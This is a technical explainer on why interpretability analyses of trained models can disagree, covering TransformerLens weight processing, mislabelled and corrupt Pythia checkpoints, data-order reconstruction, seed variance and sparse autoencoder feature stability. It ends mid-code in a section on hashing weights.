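(*x* ⊙ *w* + *b*)*W* + *B* = *x*(diag(*w*)*W*) + (*bW* + *B*)

Here *x* is the vector after the division, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and diag(*w*) is a matrix with *w* on its diagonal. TransformerLens stores the two bracketed terms on the right as the new weights and bias. The next layer's output is the same apart from rounding, but the model no longer computes the intermediate vector *x* ⊙ *w* + *b*.

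Another change, centring, subtracts the mean from whatever each layer adds to the residual stream, the running total of activations that passes through the model. Layer normalisation would remove that mean anyway, so the final predictions stay the same, but the recorded activations change. For example, a vector of (4, 1, 1) becomes (2, −1, −1), so a probe that reads the first entry gets 2 instead of 4.

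TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* lists the effect of each setting. For a GPT-2 model with the default processing, they imply the following:

| Quantity | Effect of processing |
|---|---|
| Probability of each next token | Rounding only |
| Most likely next token | No change, except in a near tie |
| Difference between two logits (the scores before conversion to probabilities) | Rounding only |
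| Individual logits | All shift by the same amount at each position |
| Attention patterns | Rounding only |
| Residual stream | Loses its mean, so lengths and angles change |
| Value vectors in attention | Lose their bias, which moves to a later step |
| Weight matrices and their sizes | Change |

Logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and −2 after centring but give the same probabilities, so comparing raw logits can suggest a fault where there is none. If the probabilities differ by more than rounding error, the processing does not explain the difference. A probe trained on the processed residual stream should not be used on the unprocessed one, or vice versa, without checking.

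Which version to use depends on the purpose. TransformerLens recommends the processed weights for direct logit attribution, which divides a prediction among the model's components, and the original weights for comparisons with Hugging Face. The example code for Tuned Lens, which reads predictions from a model's intermediate layers, turns folding off because the tool applies the final layer normalisation itself. Centring is unsuitable for models that use RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation that does not subtract the mean, so TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* requires users to turn centring off when folding these models.

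Libraries can also introduce errors. Before version 3, TransformerLens reimplemented the forward pass of each type of model it supported, and its developers call any divergence from the Hugging Face version a "latent source of bugs". A comment on *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* gives an example. Layer normalisation divides by the square root of the variance plus a small constant, epsilon, which prevents division by zero. The comment's code sets epsilon to 10¹², so the variance becomes negligible and the model divides by a constant instead. The code has to do this after loading the model because TransformerLens overwrites epsilon. Otherwise, the normalisation that the researchers had removed would return, even though every weight had loaded correctly.

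Training and analysis code can also differ in precision and attention routine. The bfloat16 format, common in large models, can represent only multiples of 1/128 between 1 and 2, so 1.003 becomes 1. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers, which matters because some residual-stream activations are that large. Fast attention routines add numbers in blocks and often don't return attention patterns, so analysis code that needs those patterns may have to use a slower routine than the training code did. If the code is correct, changing the routine alone should cause only rounding differences. If the results of a single forward pass differ greatly at the same precision, the cause is more likely to be a wrong setting, such as a missing mask that lets the model attend to padding.

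## Checkpoints and datasets that are not what their names say

An analysis script usually finds a checkpoint and its training data by name. If a name refers to different weights or text than the researcher expects, the analysis can be otherwise correct and still describe the wrong model. Several documented cases involve Pythia, a suite of language models that the research group EleutherAI built for studying how models change during training.

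### The data order Pythia promises

The original suite has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, an 825 GiB collection of English text from 22 sources, and once on a deduplicated version, which leaves out repeated documents. *Pythia*, the paper that introduced the suite, states in its abstract that all 16 models saw their data "in the exact same order". This can be true only within each set of eight, because the two versions of the Pile contain different documents. EleutherAI's *pythia 70m*, the download page for the smallest original size, makes the claim about the eight sizes in a set.

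Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints. EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M* lists them as step 0, ten early steps that double from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. Each step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so a full run covers about 300 billion tokens. That is roughly one pass through the standard Pile, or about 1.45 passes through the deduplicated Pile, which has about 207 billion tokens.

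If researchers know the order of the training data, they can connect a change in a model to the text it had just been trained on. For example, they can test whether the `step3000` checkpoint has memorized passages from the first 3,000 batches better than passages from later ones. The test works only if the script's list of passages matches what the model was trained on.

### Rebuilding a batch from an index file

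EleutherAI's training software, GPT-NeoX, shuffles the documents, joins them together and cuts the result into rows of 2,049 tokens. The extra token is there because the model predicts the next token at each of 2,048 positions. The tokens are in one very large file, and a smaller index file records where each row starts and how long it is. If the index lists the rows in training order, a script can fetch any batch by its number:

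```python
dataset = MMapIndexedDataset("pile/document", skip_warmup=True)
step = 3000
batch = dataset[(step - 1) * 1024 : step * 1024]
```

This returns rows 3,070,976 to 3,071,999, the last batch before the `step3000` checkpoint.

An index is valid only for the token file it describes. In older instructions, EleutherAI recommends downloading its tokenised files instead of tokenising the Pile again, to preserve the data order. In the instructions for *pythia-160m-seed1*, it tells users to tokenise the Pile and then use a downloaded index. The older advice is safer because one extra token near the beginning of a new token file would make every later row start one token too early, and the text would still look normal.

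Each seed also needs its own index. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 more Pythia models with new seeds. They avoid the term "data order" because GPT-NeoX shuffles documents before cutting them into rows, so a new seed produces new rows as well as a new order. Suppose documents A, B and C have three, two and three tokens, and each row holds four:

| Document order | First row | Second row |
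|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A1 A2 A3 B1 | B2 C1 C2 C3 |
| C, A, B | C1 C2 C3 A1 | A2 A3 B1 B2 |

The two orders have no row in common, so a script that uses the wrong seed's index would test the model on sequences it never saw in that form.

Van der Wal and colleagues call the original run of each model size seed 0, and EleutherAI numbers the index files from 0 to 9. But EleutherAI's model card lists the original seed as 1234, so setting the seed to 0 in the training code would probably not reproduce the original data order.

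Researchers have often had trouble with this reconstruction. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / EleutherAI/pythia issues and pull requests* lists "Has the data been shuffled?", "Replicating the Training Data Order" and a question about the length of 2,049, which drew 15 comments. EleutherAI's *Issues* includes a March 2024 request for the shuffled index files, to make the training data easier to reproduce.

In another discussion, "Reshape error in batch viewer", a user reported that EleutherAI's tool for displaying batches stopped with an error. The user had merged files of the deduplicated Pile whose entries had different lengths, probably because they were whole documents. The tool joined them into an array of 207,170,414,058 tokens and could not divide it into rows of 2,049. The error was lucky, because if the total had been a multiple of 2,049, the tool would have returned readable rows that were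 never in any training batch.

The code in that error report also returns one row too many, because it takes rows from `start * 1024` up to `end * 1024 + 1`. A request for batch 3,000 would return 1,025 rows, including the first row of batch 3,001. One extra row hardly changes an average, but a script that joined 100 requests would have 100 extra rows, and any labels matched by position would be misaligned by one more row after each request.

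*Pad-only sequences from mmap'ed dataset after a certain index*, by the Hugging Face user pietrolesci, reports that a dataset merged from its downloaded pieces contained only padding from row 70,539,829 onwards. Merging the pieces again fixed the problem. With 1,024 rows per batch, the padding would have begun in batch 68,887, almost halfway through training. Checking the first few batches would not have revealed the error, and an analysis of later batches would have fed the model rows of zeros.

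In another question, *Sequence "packing" logic*, pietrolesci noted that no end-of-text token separated the documents in a small sample. Many programs add one by default. A script that did so would shift the second document by one token, the third by two, and so on, so almost none of its rows would match the training data.

### A new model at an old address

EleutherAI later added models with 14 million and 31 million parameters because interpretability researchers wanted smaller models with the same training setup. An older copy of the documentation at Ecosyste.ms labels both as "Standard", meaning they were trained on the standard Pile.

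The 14M model was mislabelled. EleutherAI now explains on the model's page that, before 27 February 2026, the address held a model trained on the deduplicated Pile. It has moved that model to `EleutherAI/pythia-14m-deduped` and replaced it with one trained on the standard Pile. EleutherAI notes the same correction for the 31M model in *Pythia-31M*.

The following line therefore loads a different model now from the one it loaded in January 2026:

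```python
GPTNeoXForCausalLM.from_pretrained("EleutherAI/pythia-14m", revision="step3000")
```

The `revision` value `step3000` is the name of a branch, and the repository's owner can change the files on a branch, so this setting does not guarantee a fixed version. The old and new models have the same architecture and the same number of parameters (14,067,712), so the loading code would not raise an error if one replaced the other.

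Old copies can also remain in use. Unity's *Pythia* describes a shared folder on a university computing cluster containing a copy of `pythia-14m` downloaded on 2 April 2025. Unless the cluster's staff have replaced that copy, someone who loads it will be studying a different network from a colleague who downloads the model today.

The mistake would invalidate a memory test that used the standard data order. At step 14,300, a tenth of the way through training, the old 14M model had read about 30 billion tokens, or 14% of the deduplicated Pile. The script would take its "already seen" passages from the first tenth of the standard order, but the model would have read only about 14% of them, along with about 14% of the "not yet seen" passages. As with the redrawn split in modular addition, both groups would contain the same mixture of read and unread passages, so the test couldn't detect any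 effect of having read a passage.

The documentation would not have revealed the fault, because it was wrong too. It is still inconsistent, since EleutherAI states in *Pythia-14M-deduped* that the model has no separate version trained on the standard Pile, although that version is now at the old address. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) built a system that traces the models and datasets used to make a language model. It found 1,060 such dependencies for four releases, along with disagreements between papers and code. But the system uses only official sources, and they note that it finds declared dependencies, which may not be the true ones. If it had examined `pythia-14m` in 2025, it would probably have recorded the standard Pile as the training data.

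### A possible data difference in PolyPythias

van der Wal and colleagues released nine new training runs for each of five sizes, from 14M to 410M, and used the existing Pythia model of each size as seed 0. They trained the new models on the standard Pile. If seed 0 at 14M and 31M was the old model at each address, the comparisons at those sizes changed the training data as well as the seed.

Pythia Paths, an independent website about the Pythia suite, reports that the archived evaluation files for seed 0 of the 14M and 31M models identify exact model versions that now belong to the deduplicated repositories. The names of the evaluation files it links include the date 8 July 2024 and the addresses `EleutherAI/pythia-14m` and `EleutherAI/pythia-31m`, which held the deduplicated models until February 2026, according to EleutherAI's correction.

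EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection also lists the deduplicated versions in the seed 0 position at 14M and 31M, and the standard versions at the three larger sizes. This is weaker evidence, because the links may have followed the models when EleutherAI moved them. The claim is probably right, but the identification of the exact versions depends on Pythia Paths.

The measure most exposed to the problem is agreement between seeds. van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's multiple-choice answers with those of seed 0 using Cohen's kappa,

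*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of questions on which two models agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. If two models choose evenly among four options, *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.25, and a *κ* of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5% of questions. Because every comparison includes seed 0, a data difference in that one model would affect all nine results at a given size, and taking their median would not remove it.

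The effect on accuracy was probably modest. On four tasks where the models did better than chance, van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They found only seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, so seed 0 was not an outlier at 14M or 31M. But two models with similar accuracy can get different questions right, so the agreement scores may still have changed.

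A correction would not need new training. The nine new models at each size were all trained on the standard Pile and form 36 pairs, and researchers could calculate *κ* for those pairs from the models' existing answers. The new standard model at the old address could also replace seed 0.

### Older names and step numbers

EleutherAI renamed the original Pythia models in January 2023 to match their total parameter counts. For example, Pythia-125M became Pythia-160M, and Pythia-2.7B became Pythia-2.8B. A script based on an early paper may need the new name to load a model of the same size, and the weights may still differ because EleutherAI also retrained the suite.

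Step numbers changed meaning in the retraining. According to Pythia Paths, the first versions of the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches of about four million tokens and were trained for 71,500 updates. EleutherAI doubled their step labels to match the other models in tokens read, so `step1000` in those versions means 500 updates. A script that uses the label to count tokens will still be right, but counts of updates will be wrong by a factor of two.

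Pythia Paths also checked EleutherAI's statement that `step143000` is exactly the same as `main`, the default branch. For the 70M deduplicated model, the PyTorch weight files matched, but the safetensors files did not. The weights may still be identical, because a later conversion or a change in metadata could make the files differ.

### Corrupt copies of the 2.8B model

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, a blog post, describes more serious faults. Its author wanted to find out which data had trained `pythia-2.8b-deduped`, and began by comparing the copies of the 2.8B models on Hugging Face. There were five generations:

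| Generation | Standard model | Deduplicated model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | No fault noticed | No fault noticed |
| 3 | Every checkpoint is a copy of the final one from generations 1 and 2 | Same fault |
| 4 | Every checkpoint is the same and almost matches the final deduplicated model | No fault noticed |
| 5 (`pythia-2.8b` and `pythia-2.8b-deduped`) | Depends on the file format | No fault noticed |

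In generation 5, two of the standard model's file formats had the same fault as in generation 4. In a third format, which splits the weights across several files, each checkpoint was a copy of the deduplicated model's checkpoint from the same step.

Someone who measured a probe's accuracy throughout training would have got different results depending on which file the loading software chose. The first two formats would have given a flat line, from which they could have concluded that the model learned everything at the start. The third would have given a believable curve identical to the deduplicated model's, which could have looked like proof that removing duplicates makes no difference.

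Checkpoints can be identical without being corrupted. According to one of the GitHub discussions, steps 0 and 1 have the same weights in every Pythia model. This is probably because the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, starts at zero and rises gradually, so the first update changes nothing.

### Which data trained pythia-2.8b-deduped?

Researchers tracing the origins of open models had suspected that EleutherAI trained `pythia-2.8b-deduped` on the standard Pile instead of the deduplicated one. The post's author tested this by training on each version from checkpoint 0 of the undamaged generation 4 copy, so that differences in initialisation could not affect the result. If the suspicion was right, the run on the standard Pile should end closer to EleutherAI's published checkpoints than the run on the deduplicated Pile.

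The author treated all the weights of a model as one long vector and compared the reproduced vector *θ* with the published vector *φ* in two ways:

- cosine similarity, *θ* · *φ*/(‖*θ*‖ ‖*φ*‖), which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction
- distance, ‖*θ* − *φ*‖, which is 0 when the weights are identical

All the 2.8B cosine similarities were above 0.99998, because the models shared a starting point and had moved only slightly from it. The distances are easier to compare:

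| GPUs | Sequences per GPU at a time | Portions per update | Distance with standard Pile | Distance with deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 A40 | 8 | 8 | 2.36 | 2.63 |
| 8 A100 | 16 | 8 | 2.69 | 3.01 |
| 8 A40 | 8 | 16 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
| 8 A40 | 4 | 32 | 3.75 | 3.93 |

The standard Pile came closer in every row, and also in a run with newer versions of PyTorch and CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software (2.73 against 2.98). These five results share a starting point and the same two datasets, so they are weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

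The hardware setup had a larger effect than the data. EleutherAI used 64 GPUs, enough to process all 1,024 sequences at once. With fewer GPUs, the author had to divide each batch into portions and add the results before updating the weights, which changes the order of addition. The author identifies the number of portions as the most important factor. But on eight GPUs, going from 16 portions to 8 barely changed the distance, whereas using 16 GPUs with 8 portions reduced it to 2.36. The number of GPUs may matter too.

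As a control, the author repeated the experiment with `pythia-70m-deduped`, which nobody suspected of having the wrong data. This time the deduplicated Pile came closer:

| Step | Distance with deduplicated Pile | Distance with standard Pile |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 128 | 3.89 | 5.06 |
| 512 | 38.11 | 42.33 |
| 1,000 | 113.34 | 121.67 |

The control shows that the method can identify the right dataset, at least for one small model. A further test on the same model showed that the result also depends on which form of the dataset is used. EleutherAI distributes each version of the Pile in an ordinary and a preshuffled form, and the figures above for the deduplicated Pile come from the preshuffled form. With the ordinary form, the distance at step 128 was 5.14, slightly worse than with the wrong dataset. Changing the order of the preshuffled rows had almost no effect (3.93).

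The format of the files can therefore matter as much as whether they contain duplicates. One possible reason is that the files may mark document boundaries differently, since a GitHub discussion reports that the preshuffled deduplicated files have no end-of-document tokens. EleutherAI might have trained the 2.8B model on deduplicated text in the ordinary format, which could resemble the standard files in this or a similar way. The post's results cannot rule this out because it compares only one standard and one deduplicated dataset at 2.8B. It would help to test standard and deduplicated text in both the ordinary and preshuffled formats.

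The author also compared the suspect model with the two 2.8B models from the first generations, which were trained in a separate setup. At all four steps tested, it was closer to the older standard model. At step 16,000, for example, its cosine similarity was 0.500 with the standard model and 0.476 with the deduplicated one. The two older models also had a similarity of 0.476 to each other, so at that step the suspect model resembled the older deduplicated model about as much as the older standard model did. This pattern was much weaker later in training, and the author calls the comparison extremely noisy.

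The post concludes that the evidence for training on the standard Pile is "convincing but not conclusive". If that was the training data, the third file format in the corrupt `pythia-2.8b` repository accidentally contained a model trained on the data the repository's name implied.

No reproduction was bitwise identical to a published checkpoint, so the case depends on which of two imperfect matches is closer. An exact match after a few training updates, on the original type and number of GPUs, would be much stronger evidence than any of these distances. Members of EleutherAI helped with the work, and one confirmed which software versions the original training used. According to a postscript, EleutherAI is repairing the corrupt files, but the post includes no statement from EleutherAI about which dataset it used.

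## Separating analysis noise from real differences between trained models

Two correct scripts can disagree because they analyse different models. If one lab studies a network trained with seed 1 and another studies a network trained with seed 2, their results should differ somewhat even if the rest of the training setup was the same. To tell whether a difference comes from an error, a researcher needs to know how much results vary when they retrain the model and when they repeat the analysis on the same model.

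### What a new seed changes in a language model

Van der Wal and colleagues changed only the seed across the 45 new PolyPythias runs. The seed set both the starting weights and the contents of the batches, so the runs show only the combined effect of the two.

Training went similarly for nearly every seed. Accuracy improved mostly after step 1,000, and models of the same size finished with similar scores. Probes for seven properties of text, such as part of speech and sentiment, improved mainly between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

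Individual answers were less consistent. On two sets of multiple-choice science questions, agreement with seed 0 settled at a *κ* of about 0.5, so the models still differed on many questions. At the two smallest sizes, seed 0 probably also had different training data from the other seeds. Agreement had been higher, about 0.7, around step 1,000, when the models knew very little. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that all the models choose the same wrong default answers at this stage, so high agreement between seeds does not always mean that the models have learned the same thing.

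The two outliers, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, had sudden jumps in training loss. The researchers described each checkpoint by statistics of its weights and fitted a model that sorted the checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order, while the outliers went back to earlier ones. The outliers also left the usual path long before their accuracy fell. A probe result from one of these runs could look wrong beside results from the other eight and still be a correct measurement of an unusual model. The training log would help to distinguish such a result from analysis noise, because it would show the jumps in loss.

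Whether a finding carries over to another seed also depends on how specific it is. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) used PolyPythias models of four sizes to study attention heads that attend to the previous token. Strong heads of this kind appeared at about the same time in every seed, between roughly steps 512 and 2,000, but their positions varied more. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so a script that looks up "layer 3, head 5" in a model with a new seed will probably find a head with a different function. This could look like a loading error, although another head in the second model may serve the original function.

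### Varying one source at a time

A researcher can find out which random choices matter most by giving each one its own seed and changing one seed at a time. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, did this with a small image classifier and CIFAR-10, training 100 networks for each source of variation. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the starting weights varied and 0.25 when only the data order varied. It was still 0.22 when the only variation came from unpredictable rounding in cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural network routines, and 0.26 when everything varied together.

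They attribute this to the instability of training. Changing one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could store produced about as much variation as changing all the starting weights. In one pair of runs that differed only in this way, accuracy differed by 10 points after three epochs, but the networks finished at 90.0% and 90.1%.

A network with higher test accuracy than another isn't necessarily better. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times, for 64 epochs each time, and split the test images in half. The quarter of networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so the differences between networks on the first half were mostly due to luck with particular images.

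Jordan tested this explanation by supposing that a network's error on one image is independent of its errors on others. If a fraction *ε<sub>i</sub>* of networks get image *i* wrong, accuracy on *n* images should then have a standard deviation of

√[Σ *ε<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *ε<sub>i</sub>*)]/*n*

This formula predicted 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. It may also explain why Summers and Dinneen found so little difference between sources. Pairs of their networks disagreed on about 10.7% of the 10,000 test images, whichever source varied. With independent errors, that much disagreement would produce a standard deviation of at most √(0.107/2/10,000), or 0.23 points. The initial cause of the difference between two training runs hardly matters once they have diverged enough.

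The gap between two checkpoints can be identical every time they are evaluated on a fixed test set and still be a poor guide to which model will do better on new images. Jordan found exceptions, including short training runs and test data unlike the training data, where some seeds did produce better networks.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether starting weights or data order is the larger source of variation. According to Jordan's review, Fort and colleagues (2019) and Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found that starting weights mattered more, while Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) found that data order did. The answer probably depends on the model, the length of training and the measurement.

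In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) separated the sources of variation in models that generate images. They measured Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones; lower is better. Training adds random noise to the examples at every step, which is a third source of variation besides starting weights and data order. Generating images also requires random numbers, so the sampling seed acts as an analysis seed.

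They trained 25 networks with different seeds and scored each with ten sampling seeds. For a single network, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.137. The networks' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.438, about three times as large. Other groups of networks varied only one source:

| What varied between training runs | Standard deviation of the networks' average FID |
|---|---|
| All three sources | 0.438 |
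| Training noise | 0.336 |
| Starting weights | 0.294 |
| Data order | 0.221 |
| None of the three (24 reruns with the same seeds) | 0.047 |

The same-seed reruns measure the effect of unpredictable rounding on multiple GPUs. Their weights typically ended up 5% to 6% apart, so they were different networks, but their scores were nearly the same. Sampling could account for most of the remaining 0.047. The standard deviation for one network was 0.119 in this group, so if each rerun also had ten sampling seeds, sampling alone would make the averages vary by about 0.119/√10, or 0.038.

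Rounding mattered far less here than in Summers and Dinneen's classifiers, so neither result necessarily holds for a new kind of model. A few reruns with the same seed can check this directly.

Squaring the three single-source values, adding them and taking the square root gives 0.50, more than the 0.438 for all three together. Dufour and colleagues conclude that the sources overlap. That would happen if, for example, some data orders were bad only with certain starting weights, because such an effect would count towards both sources. However, a standard deviation from 25 networks has a standard error of about 14%, so chance could also explain the gap.

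### Two identical training runs

Training runs with the same seed sometimes produce identical models. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Giles Thomas trained a 163-million-parameter language model twice, on different rented machines more than a month apart. Both models had a test loss of 3.691526, and their saved weights were bitwise identical, even without the extra PyTorch settings that his earlier project had needed.

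The match meant he could attribute any later difference to whatever he changed. Changing the seed from 42 to 22 lowered the loss by 0.018, more than the 0.014 from gradient clipping, which he had tried in order to improve the model. He could not have told whether clipping helped by comparing one run with it and one without.

The original code used one seed for everything. Thomas separated the starting weights from the randomness in the training loop, mainly dropout, by setting the seed again after creating the model. He then compared three groups of three runs:

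| What varied | Test losses | Standard deviation in the post | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and training loop | 3.692, 3.673, 3.654 | 0.0155 | 0.0190 |
| Training loop only | 3.692, 3.681, 3.681 | 0.0087 | 0.0061 |
| Starting weights only | 3.681, 3.674, 3.664 | 0.0121 | 0.0085 |

Thomas concluded from his figures that starting weights cause most of the variation. But he did not divide by the number of runs when calculating the second and third standard deviations, which makes them too large relative to the first. The last column recalculates all three with the usual sample formula, which divides the sum of squares by two. With this formula, starting weights alone account for less than half of the combined standard deviation. They still produce about 1.4 times as much spread as the training loop, but with only three runs each, two equally important sources would often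 differ by that much. Thomas warns that the samples are too small for a rigorous analysis.

### Sparse autoencoders: a fixed model and a new network

Repeating an analysis usually changes the results less than retraining the model does, but sparse autoencoders can be an exception because the analysis involves training a second network.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the starting weights. Features with the same index in two autoencoders don't necessarily correspond, so Paulo and Belrose first matched the features using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

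Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose matched features between two autoencoders twice, once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two autoencoders trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. The share was 30% for autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each.

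Training more autoencoders reduced the number of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest feature in another autoencoder was unrelated. A researcher who failed to find that feature with a new seed could easily suspect a bug in the analysis script.

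The proportion of shared features also depends on the autoencoder's design. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), it fell from 91.8% with 512 features to 54.5% with 32,768. Size may not explain the whole drop, because the largest autoencoders had twice as many features active at once, which Paulo and Belrose found also reduces overlap.

Gerasimov and colleagues used many more seeds to measure how often each feature returns. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, again with the same activations in the same order. For every feature in one autoencoder, they found the most similar decoder vector in each of the other 95 and counted a match if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7. A feature's estimated probability of reappearing is

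*p̂* = (number of autoencoders with a match)/95

The average was about 0.75. They called a feature stable if *p̂* was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05, which made about 52% of features stable and 10% unstable.

This rule allows two features to share a partner, but one-to-one matching selected nearly the same features. Paulo and Belrose required the encoder vectors to match as well. This stricter requirement may explain part of the difference between 75% and 42%, though the models, layers and numbers of features also differed.

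Each unstable feature mattered less than a stable one. Removing a group of unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable features. The unstable features often responded to punctuation or word fragments.

They were not simply noise, however. Suppose three features in one autoencoder have these directions:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

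and three in another have these:

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3

Both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine similarity between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is about 0.67, so a cutoff of 0.7 gives no matches.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of something similar in GPT-2. The main directions that described one autoencoder's unstable features also described those of the others well, though some overlap would occur by chance because these features occupied a large part of the activation space. A classifier provided stronger evidence. It was trained to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors in one autoencoder, and it worked almost equally well on another. The researchers do not claim that this mechanism accounts for every unstable feature.

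Whether two analyses appear to agree therefore depends on what they measure. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. Those trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well but shared only 2% of its features under a strict rule. Those trained on 50 million tokens shared 29%. Two scripts could produce similar reconstruction scores but yield almost entirely different features.

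Closely matched features may still affect the model's output differently, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also testing whether a matched pair has the same effect.

A broader finding may hold even when the individual features are not reproducible. *PhysSAE* (2026) trained three autoencoders for each of several networks that solve physics equations. The average cosine similarity between matched features was only about 0.35, but the measured localisation of causal effects stayed stable when the networks themselves were retrained.

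### Measuring every checkpoint with every analysis seed

To separate differences between checkpoints from analysis noise, a researcher can use a crossed design, in which every checkpoint is measured with every analysis seed. The score of checkpoint *i* with seed *j* is then

*y<sub>ij</sub>* = *μ* + *α<sub>i</sub>* + *β<sub>j</sub>* + *ε<sub>ij</sub>*

where *μ* is the overall mean, *α<sub>i</sub>* is the checkpoint effect, *β<sub>j</sub>* is the analysis-seed effect and *ε<sub>ij</sub>* is the remainder. The seed effect covers anything that raises or lowers every checkpoint's score together, such as an easy sample of test questions. The remainder covers the rest, including questions that happen to suit one checkpoint and rounding differences between runs.

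Suppose two checkpoints get these scores:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average | Checkpoint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 70 | 78 | 74 | 74 | −1 |
| Checkpoint B | 72 | 80 | 76 | 76 | +1 |
| Average | 71 | 79 | 75 | 75 | |
| Seed effect | −4 | +4 | 0 | | |

A's score with seed 2, for example, is 75 − 1 + 4 = 78. The remainder is zero everywhere because the numbers are chosen to be simple. The same calculation in Python is:

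```python
y = np.array([[70, 78, 74], [72, 80, 76]])
mean = y.mean()
checkpoint = y.mean(axis=1, keepdims=True) - mean   # -1, +1
seed = y.mean(axis=0, keepdims=True) - mean         # -4, +4, 0
rest = y - mean - checkpoint - seed                 # all zero
```

If one script reports A's second run (78) and another reports B's first (72), A appears to lead by 6 points. Seed 2 raised A's score by 4 points and seed 1 lowered B's by 4, a combined shift of 8 points that reversed B's real lead of 2. A leads in three of the nine possible pairings of their runs, but B leads by 2 points whenever the seeds match.

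Subtracting matched scores removes the seed effect:

*y*<sub>A*j*</sub> − *y*<sub>B*j*</sub> = *α*<sub>A</sub> − *α*<sub>B</sub> + *ε*<sub>A*j*</sub> − *ε*<sub>B*j*</sub>

The statistical test has to use the pairs too. If a researcher treats the six scores as unrelated, the 2-point difference between the averages has a standard error of 3.3 and looks like noise, even though the difference within every pair is exactly 2 points.

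With real scores, pairing by analysis seed leaves some noise. If B had scored 72, 79 and 77, its leads would be 2, 1 and 3 points. The average would still be 2, but with only three pairs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.5 to 4.5. Showing that B scores higher on average would therefore take more analysis seeds.

Using the same seed to analyze two checkpoints helps only when the seed affects both in the same way. This is likely when the seed selects the test questions, because hard questions tend to be hard for both models. It is less certain when the seed sets a probe's starting weights. Reusing a saved list of questions is safer than relying on a shared seed, which does not guarantee the same questions.

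Sharing a seed between two analyses can make a measurement of their similarity misleading. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) matched autoencoder features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 and reported good results. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the developers that every autoencoder in the collection used the same seed. They think the good results probably depended on this, since features that start out alike may stay alike. A fair test would give each autoencoder its own seed.

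#### From two checkpoints to new models

Running the analysis with matched seeds can establish that checkpoint B scores higher than checkpoint A, but not why. If A was trained with dropout and B without it, the 2-point gap could come from dropout or from random variation between the two training runs. Using a thousand more analysis seeds would give a more precise estimate of the gap between these two checkpoints, but it would not separate the two explanations. To separate them, the researcher would have to train several models with dropout and several without.

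Dufour and colleagues' figures show how much more useful new models can be. If *N* networks are each scored with *K* sampling seeds of their own, their average score has a variance of

*σ*²<sub>train</sub>/*N* + *σ*²<sub>sample</sub>/(*NK*)

Here *σ*<sub>train</sub> is about 0.436, after removing the small contribution from sampling, and *σ*<sub>sample</sub> is 0.137. One network with one sampling seed gives a standard deviation of 0.46. Averaging over 100 sampling seeds lowers it only to 0.44, because the training variation remains. Four networks with one sampling seed each would halve it to 0.23.

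Researchers can also try to match training seeds, for example by giving the models with and without dropout the same starting weights. This may remove some noise, but small differences grow during training, so the two runs may soon have little in common. The same seed can give different starting weights if the change to the model uses extra random numbers, as Thomas's added attention biases did.

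## How to locate the point where two scripts diverge

When a training script and an analysis script give different results for the same checkpoint, they may differ in the weights or examples they use, in what the model computes, or in the code that turns outputs into a score. A researcher can check these in that order and stop at the first mismatch. This doesn't require retraining, because the training script only has to load the checkpoint and run its own evaluation code.

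### 1. Hash the weights in memory

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string, and changing even one bit of the data gives a different string. Both scripts should hash the weights just before the model processes its first example:

```python
import hashlib, torch

def sha(data):
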